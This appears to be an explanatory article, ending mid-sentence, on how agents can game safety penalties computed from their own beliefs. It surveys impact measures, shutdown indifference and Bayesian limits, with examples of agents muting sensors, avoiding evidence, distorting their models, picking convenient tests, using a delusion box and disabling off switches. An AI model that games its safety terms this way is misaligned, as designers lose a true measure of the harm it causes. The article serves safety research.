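# Safety penalties that an agent computes from its own beliefs and can game

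## What are these safety terms, and why do they use the agent's own beliefs?

A safety term is a penalty, correction or bonus that designers add to an artificial agent's task reward to make the agent behave safely. Some safety terms discourage side effects, some remove the agent's reasons for resisting shutdown, and some make it cautious where it is unsure. Many proposals calculate these terms from the agent's own predictions. The agent can then sometimes improve its score by changing what it observes, what it learns or how it forms beliefs, while the danger the term should measure stays the same or grows. This is called gaming the term. The worry is about as old as the proposals. Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015) formally defines low impact in several ways and lists this weakness among the known issues of its approach.

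### An agent and its beliefs

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates accident risks with a fictional office-cleaning robot, which can also illustrate the basic terms. The robot is the agent. The state of the office includes where the dirt is and whether the vase on the side table is broken. The robot cannot access this state directly. It receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action, such as driving forward. A reward is a number that scores progress on the task, such as one point for each clean patch of floor. A policy is the rule that determines the robot's next action from everything it has seen and done so far. Because outcomes are uncertain, designers look for the policy with the highest expected total reward, which is the average total reward over possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

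The robot's belief state is the set of probabilities it currently assigns to the possible states of the office, given its past observations and actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes the two steps that keep a belief state current. In the prediction step, the agent forecasts the new state from its old beliefs and latest action. In the update step, it applies Bayes' rule, which shifts probability towards the states that make the new observation likely. The agent's predictive model carries out both steps and also forecasts what will happen under a given policy. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the internal state of a neural network can play the same role as a readable list of probabilities.

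Here is an example of the two steps with invented numbers. The robot reverses into the side table, out of view of its camera, and its predictive model gives a 10% chance that the vase broke. A breaking vase produces a recognisable crash 80% of the time, and a similar noise comes from elsewhere in the office 5% of the time. If the robot hears a crash, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a broken vase from 10% to 64%. If it hears nothing, the probability falls to about 2%. If its microphone is off, the probability stays at 10%.

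### The common template

Armstrong and Levinstein wrote the objective of a low-impact AI as

U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R is the penalty for impact, and μ is a weight that sets how much impact matters relative to the task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, used the same form at every time step, and Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, call it the obvious way to combine the two aims. It extends to other safety terms if R stands for any function of the agent's belief state, with a negative R serving as a bonus.

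These safety terms subtract a penalty instead of forbidding harm outright because a strict ban can also block useful actions. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette, which a ban on irreversible actions would prevent. A weighted penalty can be large enough to deter an agent from walking through a vase for a small gain, yet small enough that breaking the eggs is still worthwhile. The weight is hard to set. Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a very large weight, μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warned that the first reduction that gets the AI to act may already make it dangerous.

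Three families of safety term fit the template.

An impact penalty discourages the robot from changing more of the office than its task requires. It grows with how much the office's actual state differs from a baseline, such as the state the office would be in if the robot had stood still.

An indifference correction removes the robot's reason to prevent or provoke its own shutdown by adding the difference in expected value between continuing and being shut down. If the robot expects 40 more points from finishing the floor and 5 from being switched off now, the correction adds 35 points if it is switched off, so both outcomes are worth 40. The 40 and the 5 are both the robot's own forecasts.

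An uncertainty term makes the robot careful when it knows little. The term may subtract points for actions whose results the robot cannot predict, or it may be a rule, such as one that requires asking a person before throwing away an object that could be a phone. Such a rule acts like a very large penalty on proceeding without asking. Amodei and colleagues suggested a version in which the agent is unsure of the reward function itself and initially assumes that random changes to the world are more likely to be bad than good.

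### Why designers use the agent's own forecasts

Designers need most of these terms because they cannot list every harm in advance. They could give a robot negative reward for breaking a vase, but an office holds many things like the vase, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption, from shorted sockets to damaged walls. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) compare this difficulty to the frame problem of classical AI, which is how to specify everything that an action leaves unchanged. They note that patching the reward by hand misses whatever the designer did not foresee, and instead propose a term that the agent computes automatically as it learns about its environment.

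A general penalty of this kind needs a baseline, which is hard to set without forecasts. One option that needs no forecast is to compare the world with its state when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer and the agent only has to cross the room. With the starting state as baseline, two penalties on lost options led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer's meal counted as a change to the world. Those agents scored 0, on a scale from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the best. Agents scored close to 1 when the baseline was what would have happened if they had done nothing.

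The better baseline is therefore a counterfactual, which has to be predicted because it can't be observed. Delayed effects also require prediction. If the agent drops a vase from a high building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, it will break whatever the agent does next. To penalize the drop, designers use a model to predict two futures from the moment of the action and compare them. Armstrong and Levinstein went further and took as their baseline a world in which nobody ever successfully switched the AI on. One of their measures compares the two worlds on millions or billions of variables, including the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI supplies its best estimate of how far it has shifted these variables, so nobody has to measure them.

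Designers can supply the forecasts themselves in toy settings. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues took the outcomes of doing nothing from a perfect model of the simulated world, and the agent could not alter that model. The agent's own experience supplied only the other half of the penalty, the estimate of which states remained reachable. Krakovna and colleagues say their exact method is not tractable beyond such small grids. No perfect model exists outside them, and Naiff and Goel conclude that an agent in the real world will have to use its own imperfect model to compute both the baseline and the deviation from it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) add that agents' abilities may well outpace people's ability to build accurate models of complex environments. If so, a separate predictor would be least reliable in the environments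 that the agent handles best.

The agent, meanwhile, probably has the forecasts already. An agent that plans with an explicit model uses them to choose its actions. Other agents learn policies directly from experience and have no separate component for prediction, but Richens and colleagues proved that competence of a certain kind brings a model with it. They considered agents that can pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals and fall short of the best possible success rate by at most a fraction δ. From the choices of such an agent one can recover the probability P of any transition in its environment with an error of at most

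√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event with even odds and an agent that always matches the optimum (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 with 51 sub-goals and 0.05 with 201. In a test environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error fell at the predicted rate even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

The theorem covers only environments that the agent observes fully, and it shows that the agent's policy encodes a model of the environment without showing that the agent plans with it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to hidden states and to agents that act partly at random, though the model recoverable from a randomised agent is less accurate. Even so, the agent is likely to be the most capable predictor available to a designer who needs to forecast what would have happened if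 the agent had acted differently.

### The scored system supplies the inputs

An agent can game a penalty that depends on its own beliefs. Armstrong and Levinstein described R as "a penalty function that the AI itself calculates", using its own modules for estimating probabilities, and asked what would happen if the AI changed those modules. In the template, the score is u − μR(b), where the belief state b depends on the history of observations and actions, which the agent's policy helps to produce. The agent can therefore lower R either by leaving the vase alone, as the designers want, or by acting on whatever connects the vase to b.

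In the side table example, suppose the penalty is 10 points whenever the robot's probability of a broken vase exceeds one half. With the microphone on, the robot hears a crash or a similar sound 12.5% of the time, which raises its probability above one half, so the expected penalty is 1.25 points. With the microphone off, the probability stays at 10% and the penalty is zero, although the vase breaks just as often. A penalty proportional to the probability would do better here. It averages 1 point with the microphone on or off, because correct updating doesn't change the average probability. This protection lasts only while the predictive model stays the same. If the robot can make its model forecast a 1% chance of breakage when the correct figure is 10%, the proportional penalty drops too.

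Armstrong and Levinstein considered the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure any altered version of itself kept that commitment, but they did not find it fully reassuring. The risk depends largely on how the program defines its probability estimates. If it defines them as "the output of that box over there", the AI can physically modify the box. A loosely defined penalty might also shift when the AI changes how it processes its inputs. Naiff and Goel think the incentive for an agent to fool its own impact estimate is even stronger than the better-known incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because the agent gets a better number and also more freedom to pursue its goals in the real world.

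An agent needs good information to do its task, and Everitt and colleagues observe that this need partly curbs the incentive to corrupt observations when the agent and its reward function use the same ones. The curb is weaker when the two use different observations. It would also be weak for the microphone, since a robot can find dirt without hearing. In 2023 Naiff and Goel found little literature on the problem as it affects low-impact agents, and when they described the measure with billions of variables, they assumed that the agent does not tamper with its own model.

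### Wrong formula, wrong input

Separately, a reward can fail because it does not match what people want. Krakovna and colleagues built a second simulated world in which a vase on a conveyor belt will fall and break unless the agent lifts it off. With some penalties that used the do-nothing baseline, the agent lifted the vase off, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The information behind the penalty was correct, but the formula favoured the wrong outcome, so a perfect view of the room would not have helped.

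The robot with the silent microphone is the reverse case, because it would gain nothing by switching the microphone off if the penalty measured the state of the vase directly. Amodei and colleagues similarly set apart objectives that would produce correct behaviour if the system had perfect beliefs. Everitt and colleagues make the distinction for rewards in general. In their account, an agent tampers with the input when it changes the relation between the world and the reward function's input beyond the range its designers intended. An agent that finds a state with a mistakenly high reward can go there without changing that relation. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) uses the same two categories. A badly designed penalty can have both faults, but they need different repairs, because a better formula does not protect its inputs.

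### Planned and selected gaming

A safety term can stop measuring what it was meant to measure, whether or not the agent plans this. In planned gaming, the agent's model predicts how its actions will affect the term. The robot predicts a lower penalty with the microphone off than with it on, so it switches the microphone off. This is an instrumental goal in the sense of Everitt and colleagues, because the agent can cause an event that raises its reward.

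Training can produce the same behaviour without such a forecast. Suppose a robot in training sometimes mutes its microphone by accident, and the trainers' algorithm strengthens whatever came before a high score. Muted runs have lower penalties on average, so muting becomes more common. The robot doesn't need to represent the penalty or its own beliefs. The agents that put the vase back on the belt learned a three-part manoeuvre that looks like scheming through 10,000 episodes of trial and error. They were Q-learning agents, which build up a table of how much reward each action has led to in each situation and do not simulate the future when they choose. They exploited a fault in the formula, but the same learning process would also reinforce behaviour that exploits a fault in the inputs.

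The difference between planned and selected gaming affects both how to prevent it and how to test for it. A designer may be able to remove the incentive from planning, for instance by having the agent judge every imagined future with its present predictive model, so that it gains nothing from a distorted future model. This doesn't help if the training algorithm scores the agent on beliefs that its behaviour has already distorted. Planned gaming can also appear at the first opportunity, in a situation unlike anything in training, while selected gaming should appear mainly where training rewarded it. Selected gaming also requires a much less capable agent. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not learn a model of its environment, but training can still shape such an agent's habits around a faulty score.

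## How can an agent change a term without changing what it measures?

An agent's observations of the world feed its predictive model, which produces its belief state. A belief-based safety term is computed from that belief state, often together with a baseline. The agent can interfere at four points in this process without changing what the term is meant to measure, such as the condition of a vase.

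The agent can alter its observations, as the cleaning robot would by taping a photograph of an intact vase over its camera. It can choose which evidence to gather, for example by never driving to the side of the table where the pieces would be. It can alter its predictive model so that it assigns a lower probability to a broken vase after the same crash. It can also alter the counterfactual, for example by making its model predict that the vase would have fallen even if the robot had stood still.

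Whether an agent is altering its observations or choosing its evidence depends on what the designers meant it to do. Everitt and colleagues count turning the head as ordinary variation in what an agent sees, and holding a picture in front of the camera as tampering. A robot that switches off its microphone could be doing either. Changes to the agent itself are easier to distinguish from the rest, and *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats self-modification and subverted evidence as separate problems.

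### When a route becomes an instrumental goal

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what, to look for instrumental goals. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for everything else. Solid arrows mark causal influence, and dotted arrows into a square mark what the agent knows when it decides. Influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. When every path from a variable to a reward runs through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative about something else.

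These rules can rule out that an agent gains from tampering with a variable, but they can't prove that it does. An arrow from X to Y means that Y may depend on X, and in a particular environment it may not depend on X at all. Showing that an agent gains from tampering requires a worked example.

Everitt and colleagues give an example in a small gridworld, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds and earns a point for each diamond in a goal area and loses one for each rock. The agent sees only four nearby tiles, and the reward function counts what appears in the latest view of the goal area. Stepping on one special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, and stepping on another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in the agent's view as it moves, and trying to add a fifth removes them all. The agent collects the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area, without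 pushing any real diamonds there. In the diagram, the action affects how the observation relates to the world, which affects the observation and then the reward. Their Claim 6 is that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function's inputs. The same method would work on a penalty for broken objects in view if the agent could fill its view with fake images of clean floor.

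If a penalty depended directly on the state of the vase, the robot's observations would affect its score only through its later actions, so its only reason to influence an observation would be to learn more from it. In the diagrams, a penalty on the belief state adds a path from the observation to the belief to the score that bypasses those actions. Because of this path, the robot can score higher with a less informative observation, and avoiding evidence can become an instrumental goal.

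An agent can similarly change the penalty by changing its predictive model, if the penalty depends on whatever model the agent holds later. Everitt and colleagues show that judging every future step by the present model removes this option, provided that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Further training can also change the model without anyone intending it.

For counterfactuals, they draw a twin diagram in which most variables appear twice, once with their actual values and once with the values they would have had if a fixed, safe policy had chosen the actions. They apply this to an agent that learns its reward function from a user. The agent optimises the reward function that the user would have settled on under the safe policy, and the diagram has no arrow from the agent's actual actions to the counterfactual variables. Their Claim 5 is that the agent's only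 possible instrumental goal for the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one.

The agent could not change a baseline built in this way, but it would still have to estimate it. Everitt and colleagues note that it can learn to do so if the mechanisms involved are stable and work the same way in both histories. The agent never observes the history that would correct a wrong estimate, so tampering with the estimate is harder to catch than tampering with a camera. For instance, if someone switches the cleaning robot off, nobody finds out whether its forecast of 40 points for finishing the floor was right.

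### The delusion box

The gridworld allows one kind of fake, but in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) considered an agent that can rewrite its observations in any way it likes. A "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent supplies a short program, which the box applies to whatever the world sends. The initial program passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents, each able to learn any computable environment, would use the box.

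An agent that maximises reward would use it, because the reward arrives as part of the observation. Let p be its probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least p, since a working box delivers a reward of 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), even if the agent would earn full reward in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once

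p > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that earns half the maximum reward honestly will use the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists, and one that earns 90% honestly will use it by the time it is 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration makes the agent sure enough.

A goal-seeking agent whose goal refers to its observations would feed itself the shortest sequence that counts as success. A prediction-seeking agent, which earns utility for each correct guess of its next observation, would have the box deliver something easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, would avoid relying on the box, because it would learn little about the outside world from a feed it had programmed itself. Ring and Orseau present these results as statements with supporting arguments. Hibbard (2011) points out in *Model-based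 Utility Functions* that the arguments are not complete proofs, though the one about reward is simple enough not to need a complete proof.

Of the four agents, the prediction-seeker is the most like an agent with a safety term. A designer who penalises surprise to keep an agent in familiar situations also gives it a reason to make its inputs predictable.

All four agents score what reaches their sensors. A belief state can be harder to distort, because the history it summarises includes the action that programmed the box. A robot that remembers taping a photograph over its camera, and reasons correctly, doesn't take the photograph as evidence about the vase. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a result on a related problem, in which an AI assistant can interfere with what a human sees. It shows that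 a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, meaning that events given a 30% probability happen 30% of the time. The interference leaves the human less certain but doesn't mislead her. An agent that knows its own policy can allow for its own tampering in the same way, so covering the camera only loses it evidence, as long as its model accounts for the tape.

### What correct updating rules out

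Throwing evidence away, or picking it selectively, has a limited effect on a Bayesian agent. Let b be the robot's present probability that the vase is broken and b′ its probability after some evidence e. The product P(e) × P(broken | e) is the probability of seeing e and the vase being broken. Adding this up over everything the robot might see covers every way for the vase to be broken, so

E[b′] = Σ P(e) × P(broken | e) = P(broken) = b.

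An agent's expected future belief equals its present belief, which statisticians call the martingale property. A term that is linear in belief, such as the robot's proportional penalty, therefore has the same expected value no matter what evidence the agent gathers or avoids.

Bayes' rule restricts only the average of an agent's possible later beliefs, which must equal its present belief. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves that for any spread of later beliefs with that average, some test produces it. An agent with a free choice of tests can therefore change any term whose value depends on the spread.

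By Jensen's inequality, whether evidence raises or lowers a term on average depends on the term's shape. If a function f is convex, meaning its graph curves upwards or has an upward kink, E[f(b′)] is at least f(E[b′]), which here equals f(b). If f is concave, the inequality is reversed. The absolute change in belief, |b′ − b|, is V-shaped and therefore convex. It is zero when the agent learns nothing, and evidence can raise its expected value but not lower it. Entropy and the variance b(1 − b), two common measures of uncertainty, are concave, so evidence can lower their expected values but not raise them.

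The same holds when both options involve some evidence. Emmons and colleagues call one signal less informative than another if someone could produce it by scrambling the other without knowing the true state. The belief after a scrambled signal is an average of the beliefs that the clear signal could have produced. Applying Jensen's inequality again shows that the clear signal gives at least as much expected absolute change and no more expected variance or entropy.

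Suppose the robot is 60% sure the vase is broken, and looking behind the table would show whether it is. If the robot looks, there is a 0.6 chance that its belief rises to 100%, a change of 0.4, and a 0.4 chance that it falls to 0%, a change of 0.6. The expected absolute change is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the robot doesn't look, the change is 0.

| What the term measures | Value if the robot does not look | Expected value if it looks |
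|---|---|---|
| Probability of breakage | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Absolute change in belief | 0 | 0.48 |
| Squared change in belief | 0 | 0.24 |
| Variance | 0.24 | 0 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.97 | 0 |

The vase is in the same condition in every cell. Measuring impact as the absolute change in the robot's beliefs rewards it for not looking, while penalising variance or entropy rewards it for looking. The second incentive is better, but the variance is zero when the robot is certain it broke the vase, so a variance penalty misses that damage.

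Penalizing the squared change in belief instead of the absolute change keeps the incentive not to look, but removes the incentive to delay looking until the robot can learn everything at once. Suppose the robot is penalized for each change of belief as it happens, and first takes a glance that moves it from 60% to 80% or 40% with equal probability. If it then looks properly and learns the truth, the expected absolute changes add up to 0.60, compared with 0.48 for a single full look. A robot that has to learn the truth eventually could therefore reduce its expected penalty by 0.12 if it skipped the glance. With squared changes, the expected penalty is 0.24 either way. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proves the general result that, for a Bayesian, the expected sum of squared changes always equals the expected fall in variance, however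 the evidence is divided up.

In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) call a measure of uncertainty valid if it equals the expected loss, in some decision problem, from not knowing the truth. Any concave function that is zero at certainty is valid, including variance and entropy. They call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of a piece of news in some decision problem. No distance metric between beliefs meets this condition, so a designer who uses one to measure impact penalizes something that does not match the value of information to any decision-maker.

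### Choosing a convenient test

Many safety rules use a cut-off, which is neither convex nor concave. Suppose an agent may act only when its probability of causing harm is below 20%, and that probability is now 30%. A test that shows for certain whether the action is harmful would let the agent act 70% of the time and never cause harm, but the agent can get permission more often with a less informative test.

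The agent needs a test with two outcomes, one that lowers its belief from 30% to 19% and one that raises it to 100%. If x is the probability of the first outcome, the martingale property requires 0.19x + 1 × (1 − x) = 0.30, so x = 0.70/0.81, or about 86%. This test never raises a false alarm and misses about 55% of real hazards. The agent could build one by inspecting only part of the site.

The agent's 19% estimate is correct, since 19% of the occasions on which it acts end in harm, and the rule allows this. But the full test already lets it act in every safe case, so the extra occasions on which it acts, about 16% of the total, are all harmful. The agent therefore takes nearly all the risk the rule allows, although it could have taken none by using the full test.

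The martingale property does limit how often the agent can get permission. The agent's probability of safety starts at 70% and has to rise above 80%. Since the average must stay at 70%, this can happen in fewer than 0.70/0.80 = 87.5% of cases, even if the agent keeps running tests and stops as soon as it likes the answer. The limit is lower when the agent starts further below the threshold. If its probability of safety started at 10%, it would get permission less than 12.5% of the time.

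Kamenica and Gentzkow apply the same construction to a second person. A prosecutor chooses the investigation but must report its result honestly. The judge initially believes there is a 30% probability that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if that probability reaches 50%. The best investigation for the prosecutor incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, while knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Knowing how a test was selected doesn't undo the effect of the selection, even for an agent that chooses its own tests and so knows everything about how they were selected.

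This also makes convenient tests hard for an outside monitor to spot. An agent that uses the test above can predict, with 86% confidence, that its estimate of harm is about to fall. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) explains why a run of falling estimates does not prove biased updating. Under Bayes' rule, an agent's expected future estimate equals its current one, but a fall can still be more likely than a rise, because a small chance of a large rise can balance a large chance of a small fall. For this reason, the estimated probability that something will happen by a deadline usually drifts down as days pass without it happening.

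### Agents that prefer to know less

Rabin (1995), in *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases*, worked out the same logic for people. His example is someone who enjoys grapes but whose purchases may support the exploitation of farm workers. Let v, between 0 and 1, be the pleasure of an activity, and q the probability that it causes a harm of size 1. A person with moral preferences subtracts the expected harm from the pleasure, so acting is worth v − q to her. A person with a moral rule gets the full v whenever q is at most v, and otherwise abstains. If their beliefs are fixed, the two behave identically, because both act exactly when q ≤ v.

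They differ once they can choose what to learn. If information is free and comes in any form they like, the person with preferences learns everything, acts with probability 1 − q and never causes harm. The person with a rule wants only permission. If q is already at or below v, she avoids anything that might change her mind, always acts, and causes harm with probability q. If q is above v, she picks the test that most often brings her belief down to exactly v, and acts with probability

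(1 − q) / (1 − v).

With q = 0.30 and v = 0.20, this is 87.5%, the ceiling for the agent above, and she causes harm 17.5% of the time.

Below the threshold, she strictly prefers less information to more. At a 10% probability of harm, a full investigation would lead to a ban on the activity one time in ten, so she would rather not investigate, even for free. The robot whose penalty applied only above a probability of one half had the same reason to avoid information from its microphone. Emmons and colleagues recall a standard theorem that information never has negative value for a single decision-maker. But the theorem assumes that the decision-maker cares about outcomes, and a rule that depends on beliefs breaks this assumption.

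Rabin also proves that, whatever the available information costs, the person with preferences is never more likely to cause harm than the person with a rule. But the person with preferences may act more often. In one of his examples, both start with a probability of harm just above a threshold of 50%. A free but vague test would lower the probability to just under 50% a quarter of the time, and an expensive test would reveal the truth. The person with preferences pays for the expensive test and acts about half the time, while the person with the rule uses the free one and acts less often. So an agent that rarely acts does not necessarily inform itself well.

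Rabin's model of human motives is theoretical, and Rabin acknowledges that it depends on people not holding their information-gathering to the standard they apply to their actions. If they did, they would behave much like people with moral preferences. A designer can try to impose that standard on an artificial agent by penalising it for the expected harm of its choice of test as well as of its actions. Rabin also finds that forcing people to receive information improves their conduct, whereas making more information available can worsen it, because they pick from it selectively. For an agent with a cut-off rule, this favours tests that the designers choose in advance.

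### Predictors that do not follow Bayes' rule

Ideal Bayesian reasoners have the martingale property, but trained networks only approximate such reasoners. Even good forecasters depart from it. Augenblick and Rabin compared squared changes in belief with falls in variance for more than three thousand people who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than the gain in certainty warranted. An algorithm that estimates a baseball team's chances during a game showed slightly too little movement. Their check doesn't require knowing the correct probabilities, so designers could also run it on an agent's predictive model.

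Language models also depart from the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, had models predict simple random sequences. With yes-or-no outcomes, the predictions mostly satisfied the property over short stretches but clearly violated it over longer ones. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. The model received no new facts, yet its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling. Showing it a few independently drawn answers at the start reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning for consistency. A settled average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient.

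The most relevant result for safety terms comes from a study on reasoning, *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), which tested six language models on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers. A separate model read each step of the written reasoning and scored how strongly it favoured a conclusion. The study then measured how well the starting belief predicted the change that followed. For a Bayesian, it should not predict the change. When the models reasoned step by step, the relation was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, so higher starting beliefs went with larger upward changes. On contested opinions the average slope was 0.10 per step, so the gap between two beliefs 50 points apart is expected to grow by about 5 points in a step. Random error in the first score would push the slope down, so it can't explain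 the pattern. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may do better.

With a predictor like this, a term that is linear in belief is no longer protected. An agent whose estimate of harm predictably falls as it reasons could lower its expected penalty by thinking for longer, with no new evidence and no tampering. The 87.5% ceiling also no longer holds, because it assumes that the average does not change. Entropy can fall without evidence if reasoning pushes beliefs towards the extremes. The incentive to stay ignorant does not depend on Bayes' rule, since an agent that avoids new input avoids most changes of belief however it updates. None of these experiments gave a model a safety term to exploit, so they show that the protection is missing but not that any model has exploited its absence.

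Learned predictors can also mistake their own actions for evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) gives an example with two boxes, one of which holds a prize. A sequence model, which predicts the next item from those before it, learns from an expert who can see the prize and always opens the right box. The model correctly learns that the expert's choice reveals the location. When it acts in the expert's place without seeing the prize, it treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence and confidently predicts that the prize is in whichever box it picks. This is a mistake, because an uninformed pick reveals nothing about the location. Suppose a safety term used a forecast of harm from such a model, trained on careful operators who acted only when it was safe. Deciding to act would be enough to lower the forecast from 30% to zero.

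## How can an agent lower an impact penalty it computes itself?

An agent can lower an impact penalty without doing less damage by shifting either its forecast of the outcome or the baseline so that the two are closer. Three well-known penalties differ in which parts of this comparison the agent's own model computes.

### Three penalties and what the agent supplies

To make their baseline of a never-activated AI a real possibility, Armstrong and Levinstein imagined sending the switch-on signal through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through, and let V be a list of values for their billions of variables. One version of the penalty R in U = u − μR is

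R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|,

where the maximum runs over all possible lists. Both probabilities come from the agent, so the agent supplies the whole penalty.

An agent that predicts badly gets a lower R, because vague forecasts resemble each other. Armstrong and Levinstein count this as an advantage, since it helps separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. But it also rewards the agent for staying ignorant. Suppose a robot's task requires it to flip a switch that also controls tonight's sprinklers, and R measures only whether the office gets wet. Flipping the switch always changes that outcome. But if the robot doesn't know how the switch is set, it expects a wet office with 50% probability whether or not it flips the switch, so R is 0. If it checks the switch first, R is 1.

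Another of their measures removes part of this incentive. The agent estimates how far apart the two probabilities would be for an idealised reasoner with unlimited computing power. It can't lower that estimate by thinking less, but it can still lower it by gathering less evidence if the idealised reasoner has only the agent's evidence.

Krakovna and colleagues measure lost options instead. Let reach(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already there, lower the more steps it needs, and 0 if it can't get there. If s is the actual state, s′ the baseline state and n the number of possible states, relative reachability is the penalty

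d = (1/n) Σ max( reach(s′; y) − reach(s; y), 0 ),

summed over every state y. Only losses count, and destroying a hundred vases costs more than destroying one because it puts more states out of reach.

In the experiments, the agent learned the reach values from its own moves. It began by assuming that it could not get from any state to any other, and added routes as it found them. An option that the agent has never discovered therefore contributes zero to both terms, and destroying it adds nothing to the penalty. A robot that has never opened a cupboard could block it with a filing cabinet without being penalised. The agents in the experiments explored tiny grids over 9,000 episodes, which gave them ample opportunity to find the routes. A robot in a large building would not have that opportunity, and training could then favour habits that keep it from discovering options it would be heavily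 penalised for destroying.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. *Towards a New Impact Measure* introduced it in 2018, and Naiff and Goel give a later form that compares an action a with doing nothing, written ∅:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ |Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect from auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s. Each Q is a forecast of how well the agent would do if it dropped its task and pursued goal i, which it may never do.

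AUP penalizes gains as well as losses because it is meant to stop an agent from acquiring power. Krakovna and colleagues found that, with the do-nothing baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled their off switch to reach a goal in time, while agents penalized for any change did not.

The agent can also lower the penalty by increasing its denominator. If it first raises what it could achieve by standing still, every later change is penalised less. The 2018 version divided by the penalty for making a single paperclip, and guarded against this by heavily penalising any action that the agent expected to increase that divisor.

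AUP has worked well in simulations. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis, reports that it produced cautious, option-preserving behaviour in toy gridworlds and in more complex worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. But the first gridworld tests could not show whether an agent would game the penalty through its beliefs. The planning agents had access to the simulator itself, and the learning agents estimated their Q-values before they learned a policy, so neither could distort the forecasts to suit its behaviour.

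### Shifting the baseline

AUP and the preferred version of relative reachability use a stepwise baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Krakovna and colleagues adopted it because it removes the incentive to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. But a stepwise baseline depends on the agent's current situation, which its earlier actions helped create. In their example, an agent is driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. More generally, an agent that gets into a position where inaction would be disastrous can then do a lot of damage without being penalized. The agent incurs a large penalty for getting into that position if the penalty compares futures far enough ahead to include the disaster, but not if it compares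 them only one step ahead.

The baseline also changes with the agent's beliefs. In an example from *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an agent thinks a human is unlikely to shut it down. It then sees her preparing to use the off switch and becomes nearly certain that she will. Its baseline is now a world where it is off and can achieve nothing, so disabling the switch would be a large change and incur a large penalty.

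This is reassuring if the agent looks at what the human is doing. But the penalty for disabling the switch is proportional to the probability the agent assigns to shutdown, so it is 19 times as high at 95% as at 5%. A Bayesian agent can't lower its average penalty by acting before it looks, because the penalty is linear in its belief. However, AUP also rules out any action whose penalty exceeds a ceiling, and the penalty for disabling the switch may be under that ceiling early on but exceed it later.

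The same post proves that an AUP agent judges its plans consistently over time. The proof relies on the agent never expecting its model to change in a particular direction. This is called the martingale property, and trained language models have been found to violate it.

### Building a helper

The 2018 post also argued that creating a powerful successor has about as much impact, by AUP's measure, as being one. Armstrong gave a counterexample in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). The agent is a robot that moves around a grid with two buttons. Each button gives a reward the first time any robot steps on it. The blue button gives the task reward, and the red button gives the only auxiliary reward. The penalty is the change in how much red-button reward the agent could get, an amount that depends on how quickly it could reach the button. The agent can assemble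 a second robot from three parts next to it.

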